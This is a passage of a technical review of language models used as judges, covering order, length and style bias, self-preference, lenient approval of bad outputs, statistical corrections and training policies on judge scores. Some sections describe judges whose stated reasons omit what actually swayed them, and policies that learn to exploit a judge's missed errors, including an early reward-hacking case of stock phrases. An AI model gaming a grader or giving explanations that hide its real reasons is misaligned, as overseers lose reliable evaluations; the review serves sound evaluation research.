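Order swapping lowered accuracy on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other only looks good. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 83.5% to 76.0% and GPT-4o from 73.4% to 62.3%. Soumik concludes that swapping throws away correct verdicts on clear-cut cases, and advises against it there. This seems too harsh. When a judge's verdict reverses with the order, swapping records a tie, which always counts as an error because LLMBar has no tied pairs. A single run would get about half of these pairs right by luck. If Gemini reversed itself on 15% of the pairs, losing those lucky verdicts would explain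 the whole 7.5-point drop.

### Order, length and style in five judges

To measure bias more cleanly, Soumik built pairs of answers that differ in one feature and should tie. The order test shows the same answer twice. The length test compares a short answer, averaging about 64 words, with an expanded version that averages about 178 words but adds no new facts. The style test compares plain prose with the same content in markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold type, and shows each pair in both orders.

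The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the answer with the suspect feature, minus the share on which it prefers the other answer. A judge that picks the longer answer on 60 pairs out of 100, the shorter on 20 and neither on 20 scores +0.40. Soumik ran the experiments between April and June 2025.

| Judge | Length | Style, all topics | Style, mathematics | Style, creative writing |
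|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 |

No judge scored above 0.04 on the order test, so Soumik calls position bias negligible. But the test used identical answers, which makes it easy, since a judge can detect that the texts match and declare a tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the judges tested, changed its verdict on a tenth of real pairs, and Norman and colleagues found that one small judge gave 69% of the wins to answers in one position. Order probably matters most when two answers differ in content but are close in quality, which identical answers cannot test.

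The style effect is much larger, but it might reflect a real advantage, since headings and bullet points can make an answer easier to use. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions on 30 of the pairs. They picked markdown 57% of the time, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% for GPT-4o. Two people are a very small sample, one of them designed the experiment, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Even so, the gap between 57% and 97% is too wide for sampling error to explain.

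Claude Sonnet 4 always chose markdown for mathematics and had no preference in creative writing, and a sensible reader might do roughly the same. The human check did not separate topics, so some of the style effect on technical answers may be a reasonable preference that the judges apply too strongly.

Three of the five judges preferred padded answers. The paper describes Claude (−0.12) as preferring concise answers and GPT-4o (−0.04) as neutral, but with 50 pairs, each score could be off by about 0.25 in either direction. Neither score is clearly different from zero, so the evidence that any judge prefers brevity is weak. All five judges did favour longer answers when the extra length carried content, choosing the complete version on 88% to 100% of pairs when Soumik cut thorough answers to about 40% of their length.

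### Why natural answers give a different result for length

Llama 3.3 70B has the largest length effect in the table, yet in Norman and colleagues' study its verdicts, like those of every other judge, had almost no correlation with length. The two results are compatible because Norman and colleagues used unedited model answers, where differences in content decide most verdicts. A preference for longer answers might affect the verdict only when the content is nearly equal, as it is in all padded pairs.

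Natural answers can also produce the opposite result. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight current models answer 620 questions submitted by practising physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers to each question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking, after controlling for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and its position in the list. But completeness was one of the judging criteria, so the figure combines any bias with credit for extra content.

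Padding isolates length better, though not perfectly. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padding, which may not resemble what people or other models write. In 16 of the 50 pairs, its "expanded" version was shorter than the original, so Soumik scored each verdict by which answer was actually longer. A 64-word answer may also be too brief for some questions, in which case even repetitive elaboration could help a reader a little.

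### What the corrections gained

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge, counting a plain prompt as the baseline. The other eight were:

- running both orders
- scoring five criteria before the verdict
- reasoning step by step before the verdict
- a majority vote over three runs of one model
- a vote among models from different companies
- supplying a reference answer
- two combinations of these methods

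The cheaper combination asks for reasoning and criterion scores in one prompt and runs it in both orders, so it needs two calls. It had the largest effect on MT-Bench:

| Judge | Agreement with people, plain | Agreement, combined | Length effect, plain | Length effect, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | +0.24 | +0.36 |
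| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | −0.12 | +0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | −0.04 | +0.28 |

The gains for Claude and Flash are statistically significant, but Llama's may not be once we correct for the number of comparisons. The other two judges did not measurably improve. Flash scored about as well as Claude (71.0% against 69.5%) at about a fifteenth of the price. Soumik emphasises that Flash outperformed the stronger models, but its score has a margin of error of about five points.

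The combination of these methods, which the paper calls debiasing, moved the length score towards longer answers for four of the five judges. The style effect stayed almost unchanged for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.74, and rose slightly for Claude, from 0.68 to 0.73. So the better agreement must have come from something else, perhaps more careful comparison of the content. It may also partly reflect shared tastes, if the people who voted on MT-Bench also liked longer answers. A correction that raises agreement has therefore not necessarily removed any particular bias.

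Step-by-step reasoning on its own lowered the style effect from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude, but it did not reduce the length effect. On LLMBar, it raised Claude's score from 74% to 87% and changed the other judges' scores by zero to four points.

### Does a judge favour its own answers?

Much of the research on self-preference is an argument about how to distinguish favouritism from two other reasons a judge may pick its own answer over a rival's. The judge's answer may be better, or the judge may be unable to tell which answer is better. A judge that got a question wrong may not identify the rival's answer as correct, and could then choose its own wrong answer about half the time, regardless of who wrote it.

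The medical study illustrates the problem of quality. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors. That sounds damning, but the panel as a whole also put Opus first in 69% of rankings. Ansari and colleagues therefore hold the answer fixed and compare judges:

rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer.

A positive score means that a model ranked its own answers closer to first than the other judges did. All eight models had positive scores, averaging 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest, at 2.94, and Qwen 3.8 27B the smallest, at 0.32. Opus scored 0.97, but the other judges already ranked its answers second on average, so it could raise them by only one place.

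This measure rules out the simplest objection, that strong models win because their answers are better, but a model could still favor its own answers because they have features it rates highly in any answer. A model presumably writes the kind of answer that it would rate highly. If it rates medical answers higher when they open with a recommendation, it will write answers like that and also rank them highly when another model wrote them. The result also depends on treating the other judges as the standard, though they could be the ones in error. A review by physicians might settle the question, but it was incomplete when the paper appeared.

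Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, found a similar result with image captions. Twelve models captioned 4,500 images and scored their own and one another's captions. After adjusting for each judge's leniency and each model's caption quality, all twelve still scored their own captions above average. Some also gave higher scores to captions from other models in the same family, which again suggests that shared training influences a judge's preferences.

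### Equal answers and equally wrong answers

Another approach is to compare answers of equal quality. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 questions. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10, and the researchers treated answers as equal if their scores were within a quarter of a point of each other. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good answers from other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers measured self-preference as the share of these pairs in which the judge chose its own answer both times, minus the share of pairs of other models' answers in which it chose a given one both times.

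Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed little preference either way. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%. Seven models failed a basic test of telling good answers from bad. Among the other 13, six favoured their own answers, five favoured other models' answers, and two showed little preference, so the split does not depend on models that judge poorly.

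These numbers may not isolate self-preference, for two reasons. First, the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin that defines "equal", so many of the supposedly equal pairs probably were not. Second, the baseline doesn't cancel general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, although Yang and colleagues say it does. It counts each pair of outside answers in both roles, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge was consistent, whatever the answers were like. If a judge likes long answers and writes them, that preference still affects its score. The results may mostly reflect whether each model rates its own style higher or lower than GPT-5 and Gemini do.

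Yang and colleagues also tried a correction in which the judge picks a winner on each of five criteria and the majority decides. It reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average in four strongly biased models. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction in the other three was much smaller.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, address the case in which the judge cannot tell. They take questions that the judge got wrong and measure how likely it is to vote for its wrong answer over a better one. Then they replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measure again. Any self-preference should appear as the difference:

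self-preference = probability of voting for its own wrong answer − probability of voting for another model's wrong answer.

If a judge votes for its own wrong answers 50% of the time and for another model's wrong answers 48% of the time, only the two-point difference is related to authorship. Earlier studies would have counted all 50 points as bias.

Across 37,448 comparisons, this baseline removed 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have measured. The table shows self-preference on MATH500 (competition mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) before and after the correction, in percentage points.

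| Judge | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9 | −4.7 | 35.5 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.4 | −3.8 | 65.4 | 23.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 54.1 | 20.0 | 62.0 | 19.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 42.7 | 1.4 | 43.2 | 0.9 |

The effect remained significant in only two of the eleven judges on MATH500 and in seven on MMLU. More of it tended to remain in the larger models. Some of the MATH500 samples are very small (Qwen 2.5 72B made only 20 usable mistakes), but sample size doesn't explain the difference between the two benchmarks for Llama 3.3 70B, which had 50 examples on one and 58 on the other.

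A judge might also mark its own wrong answer correct because it repeats the mistake. A reader commenting on *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, pointed out that checking an answer often means solving the problem again. A model is likely to make the same mistake both times and so approve its earlier answer, even if it can't tell who wrote it. The Decoder, a news site, has reported on experiments consistent with this, in which judges tended to favour models whose errors resembled their own. Roytburg and colleagues partly tested the explanation by comparing the judge only with models that had given the same wrong answer. Their results were similar but less precise, so repeated mistakes probably don't explain all of the remaining bias. They suggest that the judges may find their own way of arguing more persuasive.

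### Revealing the author, or lying about it

Ansari and colleagues reran 200 of their medical questions with each answer's model name attached. Naming the models should increase self-preference if judges favour their own answers because they know they wrote them. Instead, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places from 1.24. Most of the effect was therefore already present when the judges were not shown the names.

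Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the experiment by having models select text instead of writing it. They gave ten models from 2025 and 2026 a list of 200 one-sentence story elements and had each model repeatedly choose 20 that would make a good story. The models then rated one another's selections on a seven-point scale. The choices were still distinctive enough for a simple program to identify which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

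Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the analysis controlled for the quality of each model's selections and how harshly each judge scored. The estimate was +0.003 points after the researchers excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. It was +0.18 with those two included, but a more flexible analysis of all ten judges found no significant effect.

Labels changed the scores considerably. Chae and colleagues told the judge that a selection was "your own" or came from "another language model". The label was false half the time. A judge rated the same selection 0.43 points higher when it was labeled as the judge's own, while the actual source had almost no effect (0.02 points). For six of the ten judges, the self-label raised scores and the other-model label lowered them, compared with no label. Labels also affected the scores of research proposals, where the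 self-label raised scores for novelty but lowered them for feasibility.

Naming the authors weakened self-preference in one labelling experiment, while the label "Your own selection" raised scores in the other. The difference may come from the labels, because a model may not know that the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" refers to itself, whereas "Your own selection" is unambiguous. A name also carries a reputation, which may help a rival. Judges apparently can favour work that they believe is theirs, but in blind grading the text seems to give them little reason to believe this. Similar taste and similar mistakes better explain the blind results. The distinction matters little to a developer choosing between models, because a judge that shares a contestant's tastes distorts the result whether or not it recognises the author.

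### Judges that approve too much

Evaluators' errors can also lean towards approval. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied this at the National University of Singapore in *Beyond Consensus*, using 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen models wrote feedback on each program and also judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models, which took about 200 hours for five of those models. Unlike the other tests here, this one uses the experts' labels to separate good outputs from bad ones, and the researchers do not edit anything.

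Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback (sensitivity) but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback (specificity), so they usually approved feedback that described an error the student had not made. The research group AICET compares this to "rubber-stamping everything" in its own summary, *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*.

Overall accuracy hides how often judges approve invalid feedback, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25% has an accuracy of 0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25 ≈ 91%, while a program that approved everything would score 92.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but would be rejected if judges were chosen by accuracy on these data, because it accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback and so had an accuracy of about 82%.

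Taking a majority vote does not help when nearly all the judges are biased in the same direction. A majority vote of the fourteen judges caught only 19.2% of invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues had more success with a veto, which rejected any feedback that at least four judges called invalid. It caught 30.9% of invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of valid feedback. The researchers needed human labels to choose the threshold of four. The veto also misses more than two thirds of the invalid feedback, so it is better at correcting a model's overall score than at protecting individual students.

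All of this evidence comes from one task and from models that have since been replaced. To spot a false claim about a beginner's program, a judge has to work out what the code does, and judges may be less lenient where faults are easier to see. In 2023, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 mathematics trials, which suggests that the weakness isn't limited to programming, at least among older models.

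### Explanations that leave out the cause

Many judges give reasons for their verdicts, which developers might read to look for bias. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether six judges' reasons reveal what influenced their choices. They gave two answers different labels, such as a date of 1950 for one and 2025 for the other, and then swapped the labels. Other labels described the answer's author by education, age, gender or ethnicity, or as a person or a language model. For each judge, they recorded how far its choices shifted and how often its reasons mentioned the label.

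On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku chose an answer 71 percentage points more often when the answer had the newer date, and never mentioned the date. GPT-4o's choices shifted by 30 points on factual questions, and it didn't mention the date either. Labeling answers as written by a human or a machine had smaller effects, around 6 or 7 points for several judges on factual questions, and the judges almost never mentioned these labels.

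Two exceptions were Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B, which mentioned the dates in 46% and 57% of their explanations on factual questions. Their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points. On creative writing, the same two models hardly mentioned dates, though their verdicts shifted nearly as much.

The date may be relevant to factual questions, because an explanation from 1950 might well be out of date. A judge could reasonably take this into account, but its explanation should then mention the date. The reply format may be partly responsible for the omission, because it put the choice before the reason, so the judges presumably chose before writing their reasons. A developer who checked these judges only by reading their explanations would have missed most of the effect. Swapping the labels and rerunning the judge revealed it directly.

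### From a test effect to a real one

A controlled test measures how strongly a judge responds to a feature. The harm in real use also depends on how often the feature appears and how close the answers otherwise are, which these experiments don't measure. Gemini 2.5 Flash's style score of 0.72 means that a markdown answer beats a plain one with the same content 86% of the time, counting ties as half a win. If two models both use markdown, this bias doesn't affect their ranking. If only one uses markdown in a tenth of comparisons, and those answers are otherwise equal, that model's overall win rate rises by about 3.6 points, which could reverse the ranking of two close competitors. The gain is smaller if those answers differ clearly in quality, but these experiments don't measure how much smaller.

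The same reasoning changes which of the other features matter most. A 71-point response to a date matters little to a developer whose prompts never include dates. Position effects largely cancel when verdicts are averaged over random orderings, but they still matter to someone who acts on a single verdict. Authorship labels are rare in ordinary benchmarks, but they occur when a model reviews and revises its own draft, because the instruction identifies whose work it is. Leniency matters more as the share of bad outputs grows. The typical judge in the Singapore study would approve about 86% of the output of a system that was right only half the time. How often a feature occurs can also change, because a policy trained against a judge learns to produce whatever the judge rewards.

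## What statistics can recover from an imperfect judge

A lenient judge inflates the score of the system it grades. But if we know how often the judge makes each kind of error, we can estimate the share of outputs that are actually good from the share it approves. The method comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test.

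### From the true pass rate to the observed one

A judge passes a share of the good outputs equal to its sensitivity, and a share of the bad ones equal to 1 − specificity. If a share θ of a system's outputs is good, then

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

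The denominator is called Youden's J. It equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad outputs at the same rate. No correction is possible when it equals 0.

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25, close to the rates for most judges in the Singapore study of programming feedback, has a J of 0.21.

- If 60% of outputs are good, the judge passes 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 87.6%.
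- If 70% are good, it passes 0.7 × 0.96 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 89.7%.

The observed gap is always J times the true gap, so with J = 0.21 a ten-point difference shrinks to about two points. The correction recovers both true rates: (0.876 + 0.25 − 1) / 0.21 = 0.60, and (0.897 + 0.25 − 1) / 0.21 = 0.70.

Dividing by 0.21 also multiplies the random error by almost five. With 1,000 outputs graded by the judge, the margin of error is about ±2 points for the observed 87.6% but ±9.7 points for the corrected 60%. If people graded the same number of outputs, the margin would be ±3.0 points, and the judge would have to grade about 10,300 to match that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the 60% system and the 70% one, a developer needs about 350 outputs from each system if people grade them, or about 3,600 from each if the judge does.

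Verdicts are cheap, so collecting ten times as many may be affordable. But these figures assume that we know the judge's error rates exactly, and we need human labels to measure those rates.

### Estimating the error rates

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper presented at the ICML conference in 2026, set out a procedure that allows for this second source of uncertainty:

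1. Run the judge on a large test set and record the observed pass rate, *p*.
2. Have people grade a smaller calibration set, run the judge on it too, and count how often the judge passes the good outputs and fails the bad ones.
3. Put the estimated sensitivity and specificity into the correction formula.
4. Calculate an interval from the variance of the result:

variance = [ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/*m*₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/*m*₁ ] / J².

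Here *n* is the number of judged test outputs, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of bad and good outputs in the calibration set. To make the interval more reliable in small samples, the method also adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count. In 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 true rates, the 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few of the true rates.

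More verdicts from the judge shrink only the first term of the variance. Suppose people grade 200 randomly chosen outputs from the 60% system and find 120 good and 80 bad. With 1,000 further verdicts from the lenient judge, the corrected estimate has a margin of ±23 points, and unlimited verdicts would reduce that only to ±21. If the developer ignored the judge and used only the 200 human grades, the estimate would be 60% with a margin of ±6.8 points.

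Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out when the corrected judge does better than the human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even at a true rate of 50%, where the judge helps most. If both are 90%, the corrected judge does better for true rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

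They also propose dividing the labels unevenly between good and bad outputs, using a rule that assumes a nearly perfect judge. For the lenient judge here, the rule would assign about 124 of 200 labels to good outputs, while minimising the full variance formula would assign them only about 81. A developer with a poor judge should therefore minimise the full formula rather than use the rule.

Correction can also make a ranking worse. The same paper ranked six chatbots from judges' verdicts, using 10% of the human votes for calibration except where stated, and counted how often the order matched the human ranking over 100 random splits of the data:

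| Judge | Exact ranking, raw | Exact ranking, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, 40% of votes for calibration | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1 already ranked the chatbots well, so with few labels the correction added more error through noise than it removed by reducing bias. Unell and colleagues similarly argue that when labels are scarce, an unbiased estimate of a judge's reliability can be too noisy to be informative.

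Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether a system's failure rate is below a safety limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adapts the approach to this question by adjusting the certification threshold to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. The test keeps the risk of wrongly certifying a system below a chosen level, but it is considerably less likely to certify a safe system than a test that uses the exact error rates.

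### Prediction-powered inference

The correction above uses the 200 labels only to learn about the judge. It ignores the fact that 120 of the labelled outputs were good, which is itself an estimate of the true rate. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses that information as well:

estimate = judge's average over many outputs + average of (human score − judge's score) over the labelled ones.

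Suppose a judge passes 87.6% of 10,000 outputs. On 200 outputs that people have also labelled, the judge passes 88% and people pass 60%, so the judge overrates the system by 28 points. Subtracting those 28 points from 87.6% gives a corrected pass rate of 59.6%. This estimate is correct on average, whatever errors the judge makes, as long as the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs being graded.

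A poor judge can still add noise, so a tuned version gives its scores a weight, λ:

estimate = human average on the labelled outputs + λ × (judge's average over many outputs − judge's average on the labelled ones).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, while λ = 0 leaves out the judge's scores. The best weight depends on how strongly the judge's scores correlate with the human ones. The table compares the lenient judge with a better one, using the variance formulas with 200 random labels, unlimited verdicts and a true rate of 60%.

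| Method | Sensitivity 0.96, specificity 0.25 | Both 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 | ±6.8 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | ±20.7 | ±5.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.9 | ±4.4 |
| Tuned version | ±6.5 | ±4.1 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance in large samples than the older correction, and that for yes-or-no scores the tuned version is as precise as any method can be. In this example, the lenient judge's verdicts are worth about 22 human labels on top of the 200, and the better judge's about 340.

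### Why a judge may save at most half the labels

Developers most want help with their newest models, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show how little a judge can save in that case. With unlimited verdicts, the best unbiased method makes each human label worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. They then prove that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge is right about the model's outputs no more often than the model succeeds at its task. The judge can then at most double the value of the human labels, so it saves at most half of them.

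Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and a judge misgrades 100 of the answers, so both are right 90% of the time. The judge is most informative if it fails all 100 wrong answers and also fails 100 correct ones. Every answer it passes is then correct, but an answer it fails is as likely to be right as wrong. Even then, the verdicts remove only 44% of the variance in correctness, so the developer still needs 56% as many labels as without the judge.

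The general argument has the same structure. Each verdict is converted into *r*, the probability that an output with that verdict is good. The variance that remains is the average of *r*(1 − *r*). Someone who guessed "good" with probability *r* would be wrong with probability 2*r*(1 − *r*), so the remaining variance is half of this guesser's error rate. Let *b* be the share of the model's outputs that are good. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge's error rate is at least 1 − *b*, the guesser's is too. At least (1 − *b*)/2 of the total variance, *b*(1 − *b*), therefore remains. This is a fraction of 1/(2*b*), so the judge can multiply the value of the labels by at most 2*b*. That limit approaches 2 only when the model is nearly perfect, and it is 1.6 for a model that is right 80% of the time.

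The proof assumes that true scores are yes or no, that people label a random sample, and that the method is unbiased and does not model which prompts are difficult. Cleverer sampling could therefore do somewhat better, but when the paper divided an exam benchmark by subject, the factor rarely exceeded two within a subject.

The more important assumption is that the judge errs at least as often as the model fails. This is plausible when judging is as hard as doing the task, such as when the judge grades a multiple-choice answer by answering the question itself. It may fail when the judge has a reference answer or when a solution is easier to check than to find. The limit is also higher for a judge that outperforms the model. A judge that errs half as often as the model fails could make each label worth up to four labels. In the table, the better judge errs on 10% of outputs from a model that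 fails 40% of the time, and it makes each label worth 2.7.

In the paper's experiments on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the factor stayed below two for all six chatbots. On MMLU, it exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor slightly, to just above two for Llama 3 70B as well. All these models are now old, but the limit depends on the judge's strength relative to the model it evaluates, so it still applies if both improve equally.

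The limit applies only to estimating an average score. It does not prevent a judge from finding individual faults or supplying a useful reward.

### When the labelled set differs from the test set

Prediction-powered inference, unlike the older correction, needs labels from a random sample of the outputs being graded. If the developer calibrates the lenient judge on a set that is half good and half bad, the judge overrates that set by 35.5 points but the 60% system by only 27.6, so the method estimates 87.6 − 35.5 = 52.1% for the system. The older correction still gives 60%, because it uses only the judge's error rates on good and bad outputs, which are the same in both sets. This is why Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer it despite its larger variance.

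But a judge's error rates often differ between systems. Suppose two systems both have a true rate of 60%, and the judge's specificity is 0.25 on the first but 0.20 on the second, perhaps because the second system's mistakes sound more convincing. The judge passes 87.6% and 89.6% of their outputs. Correcting both pass rates with the judge's error rates on the first system gives 60% and 69.5%, which widens a spurious two-point lead to almost ten points.

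*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more serious case in biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
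| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction gave the wrong winner with high confidence, and by a wider margin than the raw scores did. Only the last method gave the right winner, and its interval still missed the true value. Because the judge is so weak, the tuned method relies almost entirely on the human labels, and the labelled questions may have favoured Gemma by chance.

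Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system and reporting the difference with an interval. This is sensible, but it requires labels from every system, which loses much of the reduction in labelling that shared error rates offered. The comparison can also fail to reveal a misleading shared correction. On mathematics questions, the difference in J was not statistically clear, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind even though the two models were almost equally accurate.

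A judge whose error rates differ between models can reverse their whole ranking. Dorner and colleagues consider a judge that grades answers to two-option questions by comparing them with its own. If every model answers correctly wherever the judge does, each further correct answer contradicts the judge and counts as an error, so the best model comes last. When they instead simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its errors at random, it preserved the ranking almost perfectly. Ranking depends more on the judge having the same error rate for every model than on that rate being low.

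One partial remedy is to estimate error rates separately for groups of outputs, such as short and long answers, and then combine the corrected results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the error rates into the estimate itself and lets them vary between groups. Adjusting directly for a suspect feature is riskier. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested this on Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked answers per prompt. With the effect of length removed, the method recovered 52% of the top two answers, down from 58%. Longer answers also ranked higher in the reference ranking, so the adjustment removed information about quality along with any bias.

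All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. When specialists often disagree about the work being judged, as with the safety proposals in TASTE, the methods can at best recover what a particular group of raters would have decided.

### Why training changes the error rates

Training a policy against a judge changes the judge's error rates even if the judge stays the same. Specificity is the share of the policy's current bad outputs that the judge catches. Because training favours outputs that pass, the policy produces fewer of the bad outputs that the judge catches and more of those it misses, so specificity falls.

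Suppose the lenient judge starts with a policy whose outputs are 60% good, 10% bad and caught, and 30% bad and missed. After some training, 60% are still good, but 6% are bad and caught, and 34% are bad and missed. Specificity has fallen from 0.25 to 0.15, and the observed pass rate has risen from 87.6% to 91.6%. Correcting the new pass rate with the original error rates gives (0.916 + 0.25 − 1) / 0.21 = 79%. The policy appears to have improved by 19 points, although the share of good outputs has not changed. An evaluator could mistake this for real improvement. The error would become obvious if training continued until only 1% of outputs were bad and caught, because the formula would then return an impossible 103%.

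Training experiments have measured this kind of drift directly. To correct for it, a developer has to collect new human labels on the current policy's outputs whenever the score matters. Prediction-powered inference works with these labels whatever the judge's new error rates are. It doesn't work with labels from before training, because the outputs they cover are no longer a random sample of what the policy writes.

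An accurate correction recovers how many outputs are good but not which ones, so it does not improve the reward. Applying the correction to each yes-or-no verdict only shifts and rescales the rewards, and GRPO removes both changes when it normalises scores within a group. The policy would therefore receive the same updates as without the correction, including those that reward mistakes the judge missed.

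## Training experiments with a judge's score as the reward

A developer who knows a judge's error rates can correct a system's average score, but the individual verdicts used to train a policy go uncorrected. To measure how much these errors matter, researchers train a policy on a judge's scores and have a different grader evaluate the result. The conclusions depend heavily on the choice of grader.

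### Early results

In the 2022 Constitutional AI experiments, Bai and colleagues replaced human harmlessness labels with about 183,000 comparisons by a language model, each made under one of 16 principles. Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels, and about as helpful. The experiments also produced an early case of reward hacking, in which assistants trained for too long added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to hostile prompts.

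In 2023, Lee, Phatale and colleagues trained one policy on a model's labels and another on people's, then asked human raters to compare the policies' summaries. Raters preferred the AI-labelled policy to the model it started from 71% of the time, and the human-labelled policy 73% of the time. When raters compared the two policies with each other, they preferred each about half the time. In a separate test of harmlessness, 88% of the AI-labelled policy's replies were harmless, against 76% for the human-labelled one.

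Rubrics as Rewards, from 2025, replaced the reward model with a judge inside the training loop. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, with GPT-4o-mini grading 16 answers to each prompt. The version in which the judge read a rubric and returned one score did up to 31% better on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, than a version in which the judge scored answers without a rubric. That gain is relative. In a smaller experiment that trained on HealthBench's own prompts, the scores were:

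| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics were about as useful as human ones, provided that the model had a good answer to work from. But GPT-4o-mini also graded the main HealthBench results, so a policy that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would have scored well on the test too. The policy also improved by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. This gain was smaller, but it is less likely to come from exploiting a grader's mistakes because the questions have known answers.

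### Why a more accurate judge can be a worse reward

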